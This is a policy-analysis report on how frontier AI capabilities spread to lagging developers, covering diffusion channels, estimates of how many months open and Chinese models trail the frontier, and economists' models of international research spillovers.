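# How frontier AI capabilities reach lagging developers

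## What can pass from a frontier developer to a follower

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Developers with much smaller budgets match those models later, often within a year, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026). Part of the reason is diffusion, the spread of the ability to build or run capable AI from the developers that had it first to those behind them. Governments care how fast this happens because, while only three or four rich companies have a dangerous capability, regulators have only those companies to watch. Once cheaper models have it too, Fogelson and colleagues argue, regulation may need the compliance of many actors, or enforcement in the hardware itself, which would take new technology and considerable political will.

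### Leaders and followers

A frontier developer is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability available at the time. In late 2026 at least four American companies qualify: Anthropic with its Claude models, Google with Gemini, OpenAI with GPT and Meta with Muse. Which of them leads depends on the measure. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in the week of 23 to 29 November on Arena, a website where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), IT之家's weekly digest of the votes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index of the research firm Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first when Kan, Megalaa and colleagues compared the newest models on professional tasks such as chip design and law in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026).

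A follower is a developer whose best model is measurably behind the frontier, whatever its country or size. The best-known followers are the Chinese developers Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM; also called Zhipu AI), DeepSeek and MiniMax. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. The gap varies by ranking, and on Arena's ranking for building web pages, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max stood ninth, one place above an OpenAI model.

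Many followers are American, as the leaders are. Thinking Machines and Reflection are young American firms that publish their own models, as does Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes Nvidia's latest release as an American answer to the Chinese developers who had led the market for open models for most of the year. In late 2025, Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* ranked the downloadable models of IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and the French company Mistral below the best Chinese ones. A policy that is meant to cover followers but applies only to Chinese laboratories will therefore miss some of them.

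Most followers are short of compute, the processing capacity of the chips that train and run models. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Some of what a follower achieves comes from its own research. DeepSeek, for example, devised GRPO, a widely noted method for doing reinforcement learning with less compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, models a follower as advancing both through its own research and through knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Only the knowledge and equipment that arrive from outside count as diffusion.

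### From chips to customers

To build a model, a developer first needs thousands of specialised chips, known as GPUs or accelerators, and Nvidia's are the most sought after. A follower can buy these chips or rent time on them. Tom's Hardware calls it an open secret that data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented capacity to Chinese companies. Nvidia sells to leaders and followers alike, so at this step, unlike all the later ones, the follower usually gets an input the leader also uses rather than something the leader made or sold.

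The next stage is pretraining, in which the model predicts each successive piece of an enormous body of text and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Before one long and expensive run, a developer makes many smaller ones to find out which designs and data mixtures are worth scaling up. According to Epoch AI, these experiments take most of the compute that AI companies buy. What a developer learns from them can reach other developers when researchers publish, talk informally or change employers.

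Many techniques stay inside the developer that found them, though. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a 2026 study, separates the techniques that all developers share from those particular to one of them. It estimates that shared progress made training 7.5 times more efficient over the period studied, while developers' private techniques accounted for differences of up to 61 times in the compute needed to reach a given capability. The 61-fold difference is the largest in the sample and doesn't indicate the typical one, but it still suggests that good methods do not spread to everyone at once.

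After pretraining, developers improve the model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Lennart Heim, an analyst of AI and computing policy, explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that this improves the model's reasoning, and that the model then writes much more before it answers, which takes more compute. The recipe for this step can leak, and so can the fact that it works. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it showed a graph of performance rising with the compute spent on each answer. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that the announcement and the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after the announcement. The timing fits the argument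 but doesn't prove it, since DeepSeek may already have been working on the same approach.

Training produces weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. They are stored in files, and anyone who has a copy and enough chips can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, but the leaders withhold those of their newest models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the month's flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and all of them are closed. Unless followers steal weights, they can get them only from the leaders' lesser models, such as Google's Gemma series, or from other followers.

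The term "published weights" also covers only a model's numbers, not its training data or code. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, none of the 16 notable open releases that the software non-profit Mozilla counted in a September 2026 report came with the account of its data that the Open Source Initiative requires. The files can also be unwieldy. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips to run.

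Finally, most developers sell access to their models through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model and receive its outputs without holding its weights. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to Fable 5.2 and $40 per million tokens it returns, as thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A customer who collects enough outputs can use them to train another model, a practice called distillation. Sellers can restrict who gets access. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, chiefly to organisations that pass a vetting programme.

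### The four channels

Sorted by what a follower ends up holding, all this comes down to four channels:

- Chips, bought or rented. They supply capacity and no instruction in how to use it.
- Access to a model's outputs. The follower gets examples of what a better model would write, in whatever quantity it can pay for or get away with.
- Published weights, which hand over a finished model but not the means of making the next one.
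- Ideas, carried by papers, people and products. A paper, a new colleague and a rival's product on the market are very different carriers, but each leaves the follower with a method, or a strong hint of one, that it must still carry out on its own chips.

Other writers classify these things differently. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study of models like GPT-3, defines diffusion as the spread of "artifacts", including trained models, code, datasets and algorithmic insights, which this report groups under weights and ideas. Epoch AI counts copying a leader's methods and training on its outputs as ways to keep up, and treats a shortage of chips as the handicap a follower has to overcome. Leaving chips out makes sense for a study of efficiency but less sense here, because governments have tried harder to withhold chips than anything else on the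 list.

These channels only partly overlap with the ones economists study in other industries. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists trade in goods, foreign investment, skilled migration, licensing and international supply chains. Chips are traded goods, and researchers who change countries are skilled migrants. But the list has no obvious place for a company that spends heavily on a product and then puts the complete working version online, free for competitors to build on.

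### Rival goods and embodied knowledge

Two distinctions from economics help to explain why the channels behave so differently.

Chips are rival goods, which means that one party's use of them keeps others from using them. In Heim's example, when a reasoning model spends ten seconds on a question, no one else can use the GPUs running it during that time. Ideas are non-rival. DeepSeek's use of reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model did not reduce OpenAI's ability to do the same. A government can therefore keep a chip from one company by making sure another company has it, but no later rule can take back an idea that has already reached a follower.

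Methods and model weights are non-rival, but nobody else benefits from them as long as the developer keeps the method secret or the weights secure. That protection is the only barrier, because a copy of the weights costs almost nothing to make and works exactly as well as the original.

The other distinction is between embodied knowledge, which comes inside a good that somebody buys, and disembodied knowledge, which people learn without buying the good. A company that buys an Nvidia GPU benefits from decades of work in chip design and manufacture, even if its engineers understand none of it. To design a comparable chip, they would have to learn what Nvidia's engineers know, which buying the GPU does not teach them. WIPO finds that technology spreads over long distances more easily when it is embodied in ready-to-use goods. Much disembodied knowledge is tacit, unwritten expertise, which spreads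 mainly when people meet or move.

The distinction between them is not strict. A buyer can take a chip apart and study it, and Forethought thinks it unrealistic to keep a rival country from ever getting a few chips to dismantle. Model weights also fit the distinction poorly. As with embodied knowledge, someone who downloads them gets a finished product and may understand very little about how it was made, but they haven't bought anything.

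Recipients also need more capability of their own to use disembodied knowledge. Economists call this absorptive capacity. For an AI developer, it means the skills, compute and in-house research needed to use what others know. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If copying were easy, they could skip most of those experiments. Some of the experiments are surely attempts at something new, so the comparison does not precisely measure how difficult copying is, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a follower need only read the leader's papers.

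### Diffusion and adoption

Most economic writing on "AI diffusion" is about how quickly people and firms take up AI in their work, not how capabilities pass between developers. ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race* uses the word in that sense. Adoption is a better name for this, and it has its own measures. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, for instance, counts the tokens that customers consume on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. In May 2026 customers used the top American and the top Chinese developers' models about equally. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds, while use of the Chinese ones tripled.

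Figures like these show who is winning customers but don't measure what each developer can build. If a hospital starts summarising its records with Claude, adoption rises but no follower learns anything. Diffusion can also occur with little adoption, as when a laboratory reproduces a frontier method in a model that hardly anyone uses.

A frontier developer earns its money by selling outputs through its API to as many customers as it can, and some of those customers may be competitors looking for training data. Forethought points out that a government determined to stop diffusion would have to block many sales that its own companies want to make and that make the country richer.

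An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending goods, software or technology to a foreign place or person. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* notes that the United States has restricted access to the most powerful AI chips in this way since October 2022. The rule restricts Moonshot, which is in Beijing, but Thinking Machines can still buy the chips freely in the United States.

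## How far behind the followers are

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scores 18 points higher than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index. This is the capability gap, the difference between the leader's and follower's scores on one date. Policymakers more often want to know how many months behind Moonshot is. This is the calendar lag, the time since the frontier first reached the follower's current level. The time Moonshot would need to catch up if Anthropic stopped is a separate quantity, which depends on how fast Moonshot can improve without a leader to follow.

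### Points and months

Let F(t) be the best score of any developer at time t, and S(t) the follower's score. The gap is F(t) − S(t). The lag L is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current score, so F(t − L) = S(t). If the frontier rises at a steady rate r, the gap equals r × L.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests (benchmarks) into one scale. Its frontier has recently risen by about 14 points a year, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 scoring 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scoring 159.4 the following April. At that rate, a follower 5 points behind has a lag of 5/14 of a year, or about 4.3 months.

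Suppose progress speeds up from 14 to 28 points a year and stays there. A follower that was 7 points, or six months, behind at the old pace might be 10 points behind at the new one. Its lag would then be 10/28 of a year, or about 4.3 months. That is nearly two months shorter than before, even though the gap in points has grown by three.

In practice, capabilities improve in jumps, when developers release new models. When a leader releases a better model, the capability gap widens but the time lag stays the same, because the frontier had already passed the follower's level. Between releases, the gap stays the same and the lag grows by a day each day. The follower can reduce either one only by releasing a better model of its own.

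Hacking tests show that a model can be only a few months behind the frontier and still be much less capable. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that Z.ai's June model was about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. The gap was this wide because the frontier had jumped in April, after Opus 4.6 came out.

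### The measurements

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open model with the highest score so far and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the gap in scores averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

The four-month lag depends heavily on how Epoch defines "significantly". ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled test results. It counted an open model as level with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the leader's, the lag rose to six months. Six months fits the 8-point gap better, since 8 points of progress at 14 points a year takes nearly seven months.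 Four months is therefore nearer the low end of the range than a central estimate.

In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag of open models at three months and the gap at about 7 points. It finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have lagged by longer, seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The two averages cover different developers, since American companies publish weights too. Meta's open-weight Llama-3-405B, for example, matched GPT-4 on the WeirdML benchmark more than a year after GPT-4 came out, according to Ihle's *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025).

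Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability separately. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. These two results give AISI's range of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

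CAISI (2026) found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was roughly level with GPT-5, then eight months old. CAISI used a method from exam research in which each AI model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. It fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. For GLM-5.2, CAISI's nearest match across all subjects was GPT-5.2, from six months earlier.

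Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed GLM-5.2 by only a month. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of The Last Ones attack on average, well past GLM-5.2's average of 11 but short of the best American models' 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The assessment gives no lag in months, and its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is based on a single benchmark.

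Most of the autumn's estimates put the lag at six to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index in October, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. It also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. Epoch's cyber figure is at the upper end of AISI's summer range, but the tests differ, so this is not good evidence that the lag has grown. In late November, Tom's Hardware raised the possibility of a lag of up to nine months.

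### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far a single model lags can differ widely, as they do for GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make it at most two months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated a lag of 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index. AISI found a lag of four months on short hacking tasks and almost seven on the simulated network. CAISI's overall match with an earlier frontier model implies six months.

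Estimates of the lag differ partly because analysts match releases differently. A follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models, and scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that choosing either one biases the answer. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, was five months old by then, and GPT-5, at 150.0, was more than eight. Drawing a straight line between those two models gives a lag of nearly seven months. scaling01 prefers to fit trend lines through many releases, which avoids the choice but assumes that progress between releases was smooth.

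Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), the report put Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March and found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. On Epoch's index, by contrast, China has never led.

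The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence reached a similar figure in October, putting China 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. If those scores are percentages of available marks, DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more marks than Anthropic's, which makes the gap look larger. Converting the 3% into months would require knowing when the leaders first scored 81.1. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year, while people have kept describing China as catching up.

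Developers also choose which results to advertise. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, not eight. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of its tasks were not public. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of translating programs between languages, they scored 44% and 60%. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Epoch thinks this is plausibly because open developers tune their models to public tests more than closed developers do.

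Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5.2 also did poorly on a difficult public test. It solved 39% of the hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive Diamond, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. The measured gap depends on a benchmark's difficulty as well as its secrecy. Every model in CAISI's July table scored 95% or more on all three mathematics tests, which leaves almost no room for a gap to show.

Private testing can also understate what open models can do. Testers who want to keep their questions secret may run these models through outside hosting companies, and *How far behind are open models* warns that poor hosting may lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running the downloaded weights on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published results.

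The models also differ in running cost. AISI allowed each model 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. At list prices, that came to about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The $85 would pay for about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model, so a comparison at equal cost might favour the followers more. Extra tokens do not always help, though. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

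Nearly all these lags also start from the day a leader released a model, not the day the leader first had it working. Epoch notes that the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. If a leader used a model internally for three months before releasing it, a follower that matched it six months after release was nine months behind. Followers may also hold models back, which would offset some of the difference.

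### Measures with and without a ceiling

Even with the same tests and dates, whether followers appear to be catching up can depend on the choice of units. Fogelson and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which a leader triples its spending on training compute every year and a follower's budget never changes. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. Effective compute, which combines spending with these improvements, grows about 11-fold a year for the leader and about fourfold for the follower.

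They then ask whether the gap between the two developers on a given measure of performance shrinks to zero in the long run. They call the measure "meek" if it does, after the meek who inherit the earth, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Every measure with a ceiling is meek, because both developers eventually approach the ceiling. A measure without one is generally meek only if it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

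The same ability can often be measured on a scale with a ceiling or on one without. A chess program's win rate against people cannot exceed 100%, and a cheap smartphone can now beat any human player. Ratings of playing strength have no such limit, so a program with more compute may keep increasing its lead. Likewise, accuracy on a benchmark has a ceiling, but the number of nines in a system's reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) does not.

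Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the point with data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The example uses METR's long-run estimate that the horizon doubles every seven months, and starts both developers level at GPT-4's release in March 2023. The follower then moves along the leader's path at about 55% of the leader's speed. Their constants give these values:

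| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's time horizon | Follower's time horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success on one-hour tasks | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours | 51% | 29% | 11 months |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% | 22 months |
| 8 | 1,325 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% | 43 months |

The gap on one-hour tasks rises from 22 percentage points to 33 and then falls below 8, while the gap in time horizon keeps growing. The lag also grows, and it is the same for both measures because it depends only on when the leader reached the follower's current level. Changing a test's units can therefore reverse the trend in the gap without changing the lag, but changing what the test covers can alter both.

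The figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The example implies a lag of about 16 months three years after GPT-4, well over twice what Epoch measured for open models in early 2026. Real followers have done better than the imaginary one because they have not kept their budgets fixed and they learn from leaders in ways the example leaves out. The example also assumes that everyone shares the same improvements in algorithms. If leaders keep theirs secret, the follower will take longer to converge with them on measures that have a ceiling, but it still will as long as some progress is shared.

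Some dangerous capabilities matter as soon as a model has them at all. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. The existence of a stronger closed model does not make those attacks less useful to a criminal. For these capabilities, the lag is the more useful number, because defenders can use it to estimate how long they have before a capability they have seen at the frontier becomes available to anyone.

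In a contest between attackers and defenders, or between companies bidding for the same contract, the size of the lead may matter more. Fogelson and colleagues make the same distinction for restrictions on compute. Such restrictions only delay a follower where performance has a ceiling that matters, but where it has none, they can preserve a lead as long as the compute gap keeps growing.

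## How economists model research spillovers between countries

Followers stay only months behind partly because they benefit from research that others paid for. Economists call this a research spillover and have long tried to measure it between countries. Much of their work builds on Coe and Helpman's *International R&D Spillovers* (working paper 1993, journal version 1995), which models a country's productivity as depending on its own research and on that of the countries it imports from.

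### How an import can carry research

The model draws on two theories of how research raises productivity. In one, firms are more productive when they can choose from a wider range of inputs. A silk mill, for example, gets more from the same workers with a loom built for silk than with one adapted from cotton weaving. Each new input also adds to general know-how, which makes the next invention cheaper.

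In the other theory, quality is a ladder, and each rung raises an input's productivity by a fixed proportion. If that proportion is 10%, one inventor raises productivity from 100 to 110 and the next raises it from 110 to 121, gaining 11 points instead of 10 at about the same cost.

*International R&D Spillovers and Institutions* (Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister, 2008) explains that research in one country lowers future research costs for firms abroad, and that how much those firms gain may depend on how much the two countries trade.

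Some of the gain from foreign research involves no learning, as when a company buys an Nvidia chip. Piermartini and Rubinova (2014) point out that this kind of gain can still raise a country's measured productivity, and national statistics do not separate it from gains that come from learning.

### From spending to a research stock

Nobody can observe a country's knowledge directly, so economists use its past research spending instead. They build up a research stock S year by year:

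S(t) = (1 − δ) × S(t − 1) + R(t)

R(t) is research spending in year t, adjusted for inflation, and δ is the share of the old stock that becomes obsolete each year. Suppose a country spends 100 a year and δ is 10%. Its research stock settles at 1,000, where the 100 lost each year equals the 100 added. If the country then stops all research, the stock falls to 900 after a year. Coe and Helpman's stocks include only research by businesses.

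The next step is to combine the stocks of a country's trading partners into one foreign stock, Sᶠ. Coe and Helpman weight each partner by its share of the country's imports:

Sᶠ = Σ (Mⱼ / M) × Sⱼ

Here Mⱼ is the country's imports from partner j, M is its total imports from all partners, and Sⱼ is partner j's own research stock. A country that imports equally from two partners with stocks of 10 and 20 has a foreign stock of 15. If it moved all its imports to the second partner, its foreign stock would rise to 20, although nobody had done any more research.

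### What Coe and Helpman estimated

The quantity they want to explain is total factor productivity, F, the output that labour and capital do not account for:

log F = log Y − ξ log K − (1 − ξ) log L

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and ξ is capital's share of national income. F, productivity, is whatever remains after subtracting the inputs, so it also contains any errors in measuring them. *Trade and R&D Spillover Effects* (Skully and Rakotoarisoa, 2013) gives the example of information technology in the 1990s. American statisticians treated its quality-adjusted price as falling by 20% a year and German statisticians by 8%, though both countries paid much the same world prices. Statisticians who miss an improvement in computers understate capital, and the output from that improvement is counted as productivity.

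Coe and Helpman's fullest equation, leaving out the labels for country and year, is:

log F = a + b log Sᵈ + c G log Sᵈ + d m log Sᶠ + e

- a is a constant for each country, which absorbs its lasting differences from the others.
- Sᵈ is the country's own (domestic) research stock, and b measures its effect.
- G is 1 for the seven largest economies (the G7) and 0 for the rest, so c is the extra effect of domestic research in the G7.
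- m is imports as a share of output, and d measures the effect of foreign research once it has been multiplied by m.
- e is the error, the part of productivity that the equation fails to explain.

The model includes m because the import weights always add up to one. Without it, a country that imports very little would have the same foreign stock as one that imports a lot from the same partners in the same proportions.

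The sample covers 21 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, plus Israel. With annual figures from 1971 to 1990, that makes 440 observations. Coe and Helpman also estimated two simpler equations, one without m and one without either m or G. The 2008 paper reprints the results, which imply these elasticities (the percentage change in productivity for a 1% change in a research stock):

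| Research stock | Without m or G | Without m | Full equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic, smaller countries | 0.097 | 0.089 | 0.078 |
| Domestic, G7 | 0.097 | 0.223 | 0.234 |
| Foreign | 0.092 | 0.060 | 0.294 × m |

In the full equation, the elasticity of productivity with respect to foreign research is 0.294 times the ratio of imports to output. Where imports are 10% of output, the elasticity is about 0.03, so a 10% rise in foreign research raises productivity by about 0.3%. Where imports are 50% of output, the same rise raises productivity by about 1.4%. Foreign research matters more than a country's own once imports pass roughly 27% of output for a smaller country, or about 80% for a G7 country.

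Coe and Helpman conclude that trading partners receive about a quarter of the worldwide benefits of G7 research. The journal version, *International R&D spillovers* (1995), also stresses that foreign research helps countries more when they are more open to trade. That conclusion depends on the coefficient d, which later researchers have questioned most.

### Disputes over the weights

The import-share formula raises an importer's foreign R&D stock when its trading partners merge, even if it still buys the same goods from the same factories. Lichtenberg and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie (1996) illustrate this in *International R&D Spillovers*, a re-examination published as an article in 1998, using the same two partners with stocks of 10 and 20. If they unite, the importer buys everything from one country with a stock of 30, so its foreign stock doubles from 15 to 30.

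Their alternative multiplies the imports from each partner by that partner's research stock relative to its output:

Sᶠ = Σ Mⱼ × (Sⱼ / Yⱼ)

If the importer buys 10 from each partner and both have an output of 40, the foreign stock is 10 × 10/40 + 10 × 20/40 = 7.5. After the partners merge, it is 20 × 30/80, which is still 7.5. When the partners' outputs differ, a merger can still change the foreign stock, but by much less. For example, with outputs of 20 and 60, it falls from 8.3 to 7.5.

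The two formulas make different assumptions about what an importer receives. Under Coe and Helpman's, a country that buys all its imports from the United States has access to the whole American research stock, however little it buys, and m then scales down the effect. Under the alternative, each dollar of imports adds research in proportion to the seller's research intensity, so the stock already accounts for the volume of trade.

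Lichtenberg and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie also found a technical problem with the 0.294. Coe and Helpman had converted each country's foreign stock into an index equal to 1 in 1985. That is harmless in the simpler equations, because dividing a stock by a fixed number only changes the country's constant. In the full equation the logarithm is multiplied by the import share:

m log(Sᶠ / Sᶠ₈₅) = m log Sᶠ − m log Sᶠ₈₅

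The last term changes whenever imports change, so a constant cannot absorb it. When they used the stocks themselves instead of the index, the coefficient became very small and no longer differed significantly from zero. Their own formula gave an elasticity of about 0.11 and fitted the data better.

They then tested foreign investment as another route, using the 13 countries for which they had data. A country's imports and its investment abroad were both associated with gains from foreign research, but investment coming into the country was not. They read this as support for technology sourcing, in which companies open plants or laboratories in a leading country to learn from it.

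### Re-estimates with more data

Coe and colleagues returned to the question with data on 24 countries up to 2004 and newer tests of whether productivity and research keep a stable long-run relationship or merely rise together. The countries they added included South Korea, which had almost no research stock in 1971. By 2004 that stock had grown more than 4,000-fold, while the country's productivity had a little more than tripled.

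They conclude that the main results of 1995 hold. Domestic and foreign research both still raise productivity, and in the simplest equation the effect of foreign research is 0.213, more than twice as large as before. But the coefficient in the full equation looks very different. Without the index, it is 0.041 for the original countries and years and 0.065 for the larger sample. Taken at face value, 0.065 means that where imports are half of output, a 10% rise in foreign research raises productivity by 0.3% rather than 1.4%.

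Coe and colleagues warn that the old and new coefficients are not comparable, and the arithmetic supports this. The logarithm of the foreign stock is large in their data, so multiplying it by the import share gives a variable that responds more to changes in imports than to changes in research. The new coefficient may therefore reflect openness to trade as much as spillovers. Either way, 0.294 is not a settled estimate of what foreign research is worth.

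In the later paper, Coe and colleagues also reverse the earlier finding on weights. With average years of schooling in the equation, import shares do somewhat better than the alternative formula. The economist Wolfgang Keller had meanwhile questioned whether trade weights do better than weights that ignore trade.

Gains from research also vary with a country's institutions. Countries where it is easier to do business and higher education is better tend to gain more from both their own research and other countries'. So do countries with strong patent protection, although one might expect patents to restrict the use of foreign inventions. Countries with good universities and strong patents tend to have other advantages as well, so these results don't show that tightening patent law would increase the spillovers a country receives.

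Ruge-Leiva (2015), in *International R&D Spillovers and other Unobserved Common Spillovers and Shocks*, objects more broadly that economists can mistake other influences for trade spillovers in a regression. Events such as the oil crises of the 1970s or the spread of the internet's technical standards affect many countries at once, though not equally, and can cause this error if they also affect research spending. Knowledge that travels by migration or foreign investment causes the same problem.

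To allow for this, Ruge-Leiva splits the error into shocks that affect all countries to different degrees and a remainder specific to each country. With data on 50 economies from 1970 to 2011, this removes most of the bias. But most of the estimated effects of research get larger, and they still include the effects of the shared shocks. He concludes that the coefficient on foreign research cannot isolate the spillovers that came through trade. It can show only that countries' productivity moves with research elsewhere.

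### Absorptive capacity

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm gains its absorptive capacity largely by doing research itself. Research therefore produces both new knowledge and a better ability to understand other people's knowledge.

A simple formula shows what follows from this. Let z be the knowledge a firm gains, M its own research and K the knowledge available outside:

z = M + γ(M) × K

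γ is the firm's absorptive capacity, the share of outside knowledge it can use, and it rises with M. Suppose K is 100, and a firm doing 10 units of research can use a tenth of it. The firm gains 10 + 10 = 20. If it raises its research to 15 and can now use 15% of K, it gains 15 + 15 = 30. Five more units of research have brought ten more units of knowledge. With nothing outside to learn from, they would have brought only five.

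Spillovers can therefore make firms do more research, whereas the usual worry is that firms will do less if their rivals can copy the results. Philippe Aghion and his co-author stress the strong form of the argument, in which a firm can exploit its competitors' knowledge only by doing its own research. In the formula, γ(0) would then be zero, because a firm that did no research would learn nothing from anyone.

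In Coe and Helpman's equation, the elasticity for foreign research depends on a country's imports but not on its own research, so a 10% rise in foreign research has the same percentage effect on a country with many laboratories as on one with few. In 2008 Coe and colleagues tested whether average schooling strengthens the effect of foreign research and got inconsistent results, though the quality of higher education did seem to matter. Average years of schooling may be too crude a measure of whether a country has people who can understand a foreign research paper.

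### Applying the model to AI developers

Each variable has a rough counterpart for an AI developer:

| Symbol | For a country | For an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| F | Output that labour and capital do not explain | Capability that staff and compute do not explain |
| Sᵈ | Its businesses' research stock | Its own past spending on researchers and experiments |
| Sᶠ | Trading partners' research stocks | Research stocks of other developers and of chip designers |
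| Mⱼ / M | Partner j's share of imports | Supplier j's share of outside purchases |
| m | Imports as a share of output | Outside purchases as a share of revenue or spending |

The first problem is that benchmarks measure capability, which corresponds to output rather than productivity. A follower can raise its score by renting twice as many chips without becoming more efficient. If it instead matches a rival's score with a tenth of the compute, it has become much more efficient, but the gap in scores doesn't show this. A better measure of F is the compute a developer needs to reach a given capability.

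Estimates of research spillovers depend on how economists count chips, much as national productivity figures depend on how statisticians treat computers. If a developer replaces its old GPUs with the same number of faster ones, an economist who counts GPUs will see no change in capital and will record the benefit of Nvidia's research as higher productivity. If the economist counts calculations per second instead, the same upgrade is recorded as an increase in capital, and the spillover from Nvidia no longer appears in productivity. Neither method is wrong, but studies that use different ones will reach different estimates of how much chips contribute to diffusion.

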